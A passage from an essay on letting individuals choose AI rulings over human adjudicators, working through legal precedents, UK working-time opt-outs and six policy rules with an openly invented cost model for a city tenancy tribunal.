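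Her reasons would matter too. Singer's only reason was to save time, and the Court left open whether a defendant might have reasons so compelling, such as public passion or prejudice, that insisting on a jury would deny him an impartial trial. By analogy, the tenant would lose if she only wanted her money quickly, but she might have a claim if she could show that adjudicators were prejudiced against people like her. That claim would only be to an impartial decider, so the city could meet it by providing an impartial human adjudicator.

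States can give defendants more freedom to waive a jury than the federal courts do, and Illinois does. Its supreme court held in 1988 that the state constitution protects a defendant's choice to be tried without a jury, and struck down a law that gave prosecutors a veto in certain cases. Illinois therefore lets a person accused of murder choose a judge over a jury, but does not let a company sell him AI therapy. The two rules are consistent, because a judge is a qualified human and the state has long regulated judges. But Illinois still holds jury trials, which shows that letting individuals refuse one important form of human judgment need not destroy it.

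### Limits that litigants cannot waive

A related line of cases comes closer to a collective right. Article III of the US Constitution gives federal judges tenure for life so that they can decide independently of Congress and the president. Litigants sometimes prefer an official without that protection because the process is quicker or cheaper. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986), a customer brought a claim against his broker before a federal agency, lost on the broker's counterclaim, and then argued that only a court should have heard the counterclaim.

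The Supreme Court held that he had waived his personal right to an independent judge by choosing the agency. But it also held that Article III protects the courts' place in the system of government. Consent could not settle that issue, because the limits served "institutional interests that the parties cannot be expected to protect". This reasoning closely matches the argument for a collective right to human judgment.

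The customer still lost, because the Court found that Congress had taken little power from the judges. The agency dealt with a narrow area of law, litigants could choose to go to court instead, and judges could review the agency's decisions. The Court distinguished this arrangement from a set of tribunals equipped to take over all of the federal courts' work without their supervision.

In *Wellness International Network v. Sharif* (2015), the US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to bankruptcy judges, who serve fixed terms. It held that litigants may consent to have them decide certain claims that would otherwise need a life-tenured judge, as long as life-tenured judges keep control of the process. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that private parties' consent can't authorise a breach of the separation of powers.

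These decisions are about judicial independence, and none involved a proposal to replace a human. The tenant couldn't rely on them directly, because an American city tribunal isn't a federal court. But their reasoning fits her case better than anything in the law on automated decisions. Her consent wouldn't remove the residents' interest in their tribunal, and the city would still have to ask whether her choice, together with everyone else's, threatened that interest. The Supreme Court has never said what share of their business the federal courts could lose before the loss became such a threat.

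## Opt-out rules meant to preserve the capacity

A city that wanted to let the tenant have an AI ruling and still keep its adjudicators could set a limit on how many disputes it was willing to lose. It could also look for a rule under which the number mattered less. Six rules attempt one or the other:

| Rule | How it works | Decline it mainly prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax funding | Anyone may choose the AI, and taxes support the human tribunal | Rising prices | Adapts general arguments for subsidies |
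| Ceiling | A lottery admits people to the AI up to a fixed share of disputes | Loss of practice | Draws on published work about lotteries; the ceiling itself is devised for this example |
| Sample | Everyone who asks gets an AI ruling, and adjudicators also decide some of the same disputes | Loss of practice, unnoticed AI mistakes | Devised for this example |
| Reserved cases | Disputes that raise new legal questions stay with humans | Loss of precedents | Devised for this example |
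| Contribution | People who opt out pay a levy or serve on a human panel | Rising prices, loss of supporters | Proposed for vaccination |
| Hybrid | The AI drafts every ruling and an adjudicator signs it | Loss of precedents | Offered in arbitration and tested in experiments |

The earlier tribunal model, with its invented costs, can show what each rule would do. The city needs 20 adjudicators who each decide 120 disputes a year, or 2,400 in all. The rules face a hard test if people in 9,000 of the 10,000 disputes want the AI.

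### Paying for the tribunal from taxes

If taxes cover the tribunal's $2 million of fixed costs, people who leave no longer raise the price for those who stay. A hearing costs its users $300 and an AI ruling costs them $100. The share who opt out is then:

*x* = 200/*V*

Here *V* is still the most that any resident would pay for a human hearing instead of an AI ruling. The equation has only one solution, so there is no tipping point. When *V* was $1,160, the tribunal lost every case, but with tax funding it would lose only 17 per cent.

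But taxes can't make residents want human hearings. If *V* fell to about $222, 90 per cent would opt out without any spiral, and the tribunal would keep 1,000 disputes. Twenty adjudicators would then have 50 each, less than half the practice they need. The city could instead dismiss twelve of them and give the other eight enough practice.

With only 1,000 hearings left, the fixed cost per hearing would also rise from $200 to $2,000, which would draw the attention of any councillor looking for savings.

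This rule costs the tenant only her taxes and the AI's fee, which makes it the best of the six for her, but it relies on few people wanting what she wants. The American military draft may show what happens when many people want to opt out. It collapsed towards the end of the Vietnam War despite public money and the threat of prison. Raley argues in *How Conscientious Objectors Killed the Draft* that the Supreme Court's broad reading of the exemption for conscientious objectors made exemptions soar, and that this caused the collapse. The war was also deeply unpopular, so it is hard to tell how much the exemption contributed.

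### Limiting opt-outs by lottery

A ceiling directly limits the number of opt-outs. If taxes cover the fixed costs, the city can allow 7,600 opt-outs and keep the 2,400 disputes it needs. When 9,000 people ask, each has an 84 per cent chance of an AI ruling, and the other 1,400 must go to an adjudicator. If users had to cover the fixed costs, the ceiling would have to be lower, since the tipping point in the model can come at 62 per cent.

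Whether a lottery is the fair way to choose depends on what the losers could still get later. In *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, Hersch and Rowe distinguish scarcity, where some people will never get the good, from a bottleneck, where there isn't enough of it right now. They favour lotteries for scarcity because a lottery can share out the chances fairly, and they think the arguments for queues have merit in bottlenecks. For the tenant, an AI ruling is scarce, even though an annual ceiling looks like a bottleneck. The city could offer her a ruling next January, but she needs her deposit now, and an adjudicator might see her before then. A lottery therefore suits her case better.

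One weakness of the lottery is that it doesn't account for how much people care. Someone who slightly prefers the AI has the same chance as someone who dreads the adjudicators, and if entering is free, people with slight preferences have no reason to stay out. A company with 300 disputes also gets 300 draws and can expect to win about 250 of them, while a tenant with one dispute risks losing her only draw.

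A tenant who loses the draw bears the whole burden of the rule, because a human decides her case when she wanted an AI to. She might accept this more readily if the city knew that its adjudicators needed her case, but the figure of 120 disputes is a guess.

### Human rulings on a random sample

The lottery sends 1,400 unwilling people to the adjudicators because the adjudicators need 1,400 more disputes. The city could get the same practice by giving all 9,000 people their AI rulings and having adjudicators decide 1,400 of those disputes as well. That is about 16 per cent of them. In general, if a share *x* of disputes goes to the AI, the share of those that humans must also decide is:

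(2,400 − 10,000(1 − *x*)) / 10,000*x*

| Disputes that go to the AI | Left for humans alone | Sample needed | Share of AI disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 2,400 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 400 | 5% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,400 | 16% |
| 100% | 0 | 2,400 | 24% |

So even if nobody wanted a human, the adjudicators could stay in practice by deciding fewer than a quarter of the disputes. At $300 each, the 1,400 extra decisions would cost $420,000, or about $47 for every person who chose the AI.

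The sample would also test the AI. If adjudicators disagreed with it in 10 per cent of the sampled disputes, the rate across all 9,000 would very probably be between 8 and 12 per cent. The city could give the files on which they disagreed to a third person, because a disagreement doesn't show who was wrong. For the test to work, adjudicators must decide before they see the AI's ruling, and the city must choose the disputes at random. If people could volunteer, the sample might consist mostly of those who had lost.

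It is hard to see how a tenant in the sample is overridden if the AI's ruling takes effect at once and an adjudicator later works through a copy of the file. She has her deposit, and nobody has replaced the decider she chose. She does lose a little privacy, because one more person has seen photographs of her flat, and the city should warn her about that beforehand.

If the city summons her to a second hearing but lets the AI's ruling stand, it takes a morning from her for other people's benefit. That is closer to jury service than to an override, and the city should pay her for it. If the human ruling prevails whenever the two differ, the city has overridden her. If the rulings differed in 10 per cent of the sample, the result would change for only 140 of the 9,000, but all 1,400 people in the sample would have to wait to learn whether theirs had changed.

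An advisory ruling can also cause harm. Suppose the AI awards the tenant her deposit and the adjudicator later concludes that the landlord should have won. If the city doesn't tell the landlord, it is hiding a possible injustice from him, but if it does, he will want to appeal, and the tenant may face the human judgment she thought she had avoided. The most honest solution seems to be for the city to tell both sides before they opt out that it will disclose any such disagreement, and then let the loser appeal on the usual terms. This would make the AI ruling slightly less final for people in the sample.

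The practice may also be poor. An adjudicator who knows that her ruling will have no effect may take less care over it, and she can't learn to question an evasive witness by reading files. She would have to learn that from the 1,000 disputes that still go to human hearings. And the sample doesn't help a resident who objects to machines ruling in the city's name, because a machine would still make 9,000 rulings.

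### Keeping new questions for human judges

A random sample will miss most of the disputes that could set a precedent. If one dispute in 50 raises a new question, as supposed earlier, the city could reserve those 200 for adjudicators and allow a choice in the rest. A tenant with an ordinary deposit dispute would lose nothing, but the tenant whose electric bicycle caught fire could not choose who decides the case.

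This protects the law but not the judges' skills, because 200 disputes a year are not enough to keep even two adjudicators in practice.

It also requires someone to recognise a new question when it arrives. Suppose the city's screening catches 90 per cent of the 200 new questions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 routine disputes. It would send 180 disputes to adjudicators correctly and 490 by mistake, so nearly three-quarters of the people sent there would not need to be. The adjudicators could release those people after reading the papers. The 20 missed questions would be harder to put right, because nobody would be looking for them. If the AI did the screening, it might also overlook the questions it was worst at answering.

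A landlord company could no longer avoid an unwelcome precedent by persuading the tenant to accept a quick AI ruling, though it could still avoid one by settling, as it can now.

### Asking for something in return

Philosophers have developed the idea of a contribution in most detail for parents who refuse to vaccinate their children. The debate began with exemptions that were simply tedious to get. In *Improving Nonmedical Vaccine Exemption Policies*, Navin and Largent opposed abolishing nonmedical exemptions and preferred to make them more burdensome, as Michigan had done by requiring parents to attend an education session. Exemptions there fell by 39 per cent the following year.

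In *Liberty, Fairness, and the “Contribution Model” for Nonmedical Vaccine Exemption Policies*, Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu replied that such a burden exempts people without making them give anything back. They would require objecting parents to contribute to public health in some other way, such as by giving money for research or helping prepare healthy school meals. The same criticism would apply to a city that tried to discourage opt-outs with a long form. The form might take the tenant an afternoon to complete, but it wouldn't help the tribunal unless it changed her mind.

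Under a levy, each person who opts out could pay $200, the share of the tribunal's fixed costs that he or she would otherwise have covered. A human hearing would then stay at $500 and an AI ruling would cost $300 including the levy, so the difference would be $200 however many other people opt out. The levy removes the cost spiral, as tax funding does, but the money comes from people with disputes instead of taxpayers in general.

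The levy could also rise as the threat to the capacity grows. In *Conscientious objection to vaccination*, Clarke, Giubilini and Walker (2017) argue that what objectors owe should depend partly on whether their numbers threaten herd immunity. If they do, the requirements could become so onerous that objecting would be allowed in principle but impossible in practice. In the model, if 90 per cent of residents opted out under a $200 levy, raising it to $231 would reduce that to 76 per cent, which would give the adjudicators enough work.

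The higher levy looks painless in the model because the people it deters are those who cared most about a human hearing in the first place. In a real city, they would include tenants who badly wanted the AI but couldn't afford $231. A rising levy therefore acts as a ceiling on opt-outs that selects people by wealth instead of by lot.

Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say exactly what contribution would match one missed vaccination, and that objectors may regard it as a punishment. They answer that a roughly comparable contribution is enough, as it was for conscientious objectors to military service. They also note that burdens on people seeking exemptions may fall hardest on the worst-off, who may lack the time or transport to meet them. The city could reduce that unfairness by scaling the levy to income, but a tenant who feared prejudice from human adjudicators would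 still have to help pay them.

Service on a human panel might suit her better. Suppose three lay members sit with an adjudicator on each of the 1,400 sampled disputes and hear four a day. That takes 1,050 days of service, so only about one in nine of the tenants who opted out would have to serve for a day. A tenant who expected prejudice would be well placed to notice it in someone else's hearing. Panel members would also see what the tribunal did and what it lacked, so they might replace some of the informed critics it lost when tenants opted out. But the adjudicators would still have too few disputes, so this rule needs to be combined with the sample or a ceiling.

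### Human sign-off for everyone

The hybrid rule removes the choice. The AI drafts all 10,000 rulings, and an adjudicator approves or changes each one. Nobody can opt out, so there is no spiral, and every ruling has a human author of a sort and can count as a precedent. The tenant gets a ruling faster than through a hearing, but a human still decides. The residents who wanted human judgment also give something up, because none of them can get a ruling drafted by a person.

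The rule's weakness is that sign-off can shrink to almost nothing. An adjudicator who spent ten minutes on each draft could approve all 10,000 in 1,667 hours, about a year's work. The tribunal could then report that a human had decided every dispute, even though its only judge rarely exercised any judgment. Most residents might not object, since the depth of review had little effect on fairness ratings in the experiments on hybrid judges.

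No study seems to have measured whether judges keep their skills by signing drafts. The experiments with fraction problems suggest they may not, because a finished draft is much more like an answer than a hint. Adjudicators who only sign drafts would probably stay familiar with the law and the usual disputes, but get worse at working out the facts of a case from a pile of papers.

The city could guard against this by having adjudicators write their own ruling before they open the draft. It would have to do this in 24 per cent of cases to give 20 adjudicators 120 such disputes each, which is also the share of cases in the sample when everyone chooses the AI. It could also plant mistakes in some drafts, as airport security services add images of fake weapons to scans of bags. If adjudicators change only 1 per cent of drafts, the AI may be excellent or nobody may be reading the drafts, and the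 city could tell which by checking whether adjudicators catch the planted mistakes.

With these safeguards the hybrid could keep real skill. Without them it would mostly keep the appearance.

### Consent under pressure

All the rules except the hybrid depend on people choosing the AI freely. A large landlord could undermine this by giving new tenants a consent form along with their keys. British employment law has had a similar opt-out since 1998. An EU directive limited the average working week to 48 hours but allowed member states to let individual workers agree to more, and Britain made that option generally available.

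On paper, these workers are well protected. The opt-out requires their written agreement, and Mondaq's *The Working Time Regulations 1998* explains that dismissing someone for refusing is automatically unfair. They can also cancel the agreement with seven days' notice, or up to three months' if the agreement says so.

In practice, it mattered a great deal when workers were asked to sign. *Opting Out of the 48-Hour Week* (Barnard, Deakin and Hobbs, 2004) draws on 40 interviews, including some with managers at 13 employers chosen for variety rather than as a representative sample. New staff generally received the opt-out form at induction with their other paperwork, and one investment bank made the opt-out a standard term of its contracts. Some pressure came from loyalty to colleagues rather than from the employer. A hospital director described operating theatre staff who wanted shorter hours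 but didn't want to let the others down.

Other workers were willing to opt out. Service engineers earned about £50,000 a year, a third of it from overtime, and several unions accepted that money was the main reason people signed.

The European Commission's *Re-exam of Directive 93/104/EC* (2003) found it reasonable to suppose that signing the opt-out together with the job contract compromises a worker's freedom of choice. It cited an employers' survey in which 33 per cent of British workers had signed, although only about 16 per cent usually worked more than 48 hours. Employers had an innocent reason to collect signatures, because they no longer had to record the hours of anyone who had signed, so the gap doesn't prove coercion. But it shows that the number of opt-outs can be a poor guide to how many people want what they have opted for.

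Surveys from opposite sides of the dispute nearly agree on the extent of the pressure to sign opt-outs, though each side stressed a different part of the result. Personnel Today reported research by the professional body for personnel managers, which found that about three-quarters of those who signed did so by choice. Eurofound's *Unions launch new campaign against long working hours* reported a poll for the Trades Union Congress, in which one in four said they had been given no choice.

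If a quarter of the tribunal's 9,000 opt-outs were equally unfree, 2,250 tenants would have lost a human hearing without really choosing to. If they all went back to the adjudicators, the adjudicators would hear 3,250 disputes, more than the 2,400 the tribunal needs, and the city could drop the ceiling and the sample. The city should therefore make sure people are choosing freely before it restricts tenants who do want to opt out.

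The European Commission proposed better safeguards in 2004. According to Eurofound's *UK reaction to European Commission working time proposals* (2004), the changes would have barred workers from opting out when they signed their contracts or during probation, and each opt-out would have lapsed after a year unless renewed. A collective agreement would also generally have had to permit opt-outs. Employers objected that this gave unions a veto over an individual's decision, which is the tenant's complaint against the residents. The Trades Union Congress wanted no opt-out at all. According to the British guidance *Maximum weekly working hours*, workers can still opt out indefinitely.

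The tribunal can adopt the timing safeguards more easily than an employer can, because a dispute has a definite beginning. The city could accept consent only after a dispute had arisen and only for that dispute, and it could let either side withdraw until the AI had ruled. It would also have to forbid landlords from punishing tenants who refused. A right to withdraw would not be enough on its own. Personnel Today noted that very few workers used their right to withdraw, and that some may not have known they had it.

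Easy opt-outs can also remove the pressure to fix what people are escaping. Barnard and colleagues studied a food manufacturer's subsidiary where the standard week was 57½ hours. The personnel director accepted that tired workers were unproductive, but the workers had taken out mortgages based on their overtime, and the company thought losing the opt-out would help it negotiate shorter hours. A city whose impatient tenants could all turn to the AI might never shorten the queue for adjudicators. Barnard and colleagues doubted, though, that abolishing the opt-out alone would have changed much in Britain, because most workplaces had no collective bargaining to agree on anything better. Closing the AI option would not shorten the tribunal's queue either, unless the council also paid for more hearings.

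### What each side could accept

The three positions would judge the rules roughly like this:

| Rule | Binding right | Individual choice | Right with exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax funding | No | Yes | While few people leave |
| Ceiling | No | No | As a last resort |
| Sample | Only if the human ruling prevails | Yes, if it is advisory and on paper | Yes |
| Reserved cases | No, since most disputes could still leave | Perhaps, if very few | Yes |
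| Contribution | No | If it is small | Yes |
| Hybrid | If the review is thorough | No | No, since it exempts nobody |

Not all defenders of a binding right would agree with their column. Those who care mainly about keeping competent judges could accept an advisory sample if it worked. Those who value the shared practice might favor panel service, which has dissenting members take part in other people's human hearings even if they don't have their own. Those who think only a human can rule in the residents' name could accept neither, and would also reject a hybrid in which the adjudicator only signs the AI's decision.

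Defenders of exemptions think the order of the rules matters because the city is not allowed to turn 1,400 people away by lottery if a sample would keep its adjudicators just as competent.

Defenders of individual choice and defenders of exemptions could probably agree on a combination in which the city funds the tribunal from taxes, reserves new questions for humans and uses an advisory sample to give adjudicators the rest of the practice they need. If 9,000 people asked for the AI, about 180 of their disputes would raise new questions and go to adjudicators. Adjudicators would also decide the 1,000 disputes in which nobody wanted the AI, for a total of 1,180. They would then need an advisory sample of another 1,220 of the remaining 8,820 disputes, or about 14 per cent. If the city could identify new questions reliably, it would override the choice of 2 per cent of those who asked for the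 AI.

These figures assume that 120 disputes a year are enough for each adjudicator. If tests showed that an adjudicator needed 300, the sample would have to cover 55 per cent of the AI's disputes and would cost more than $1.4 million a year. The residents would be paying humans to redo more than half of the AI's work, and some would question whether the AI was worth buying.
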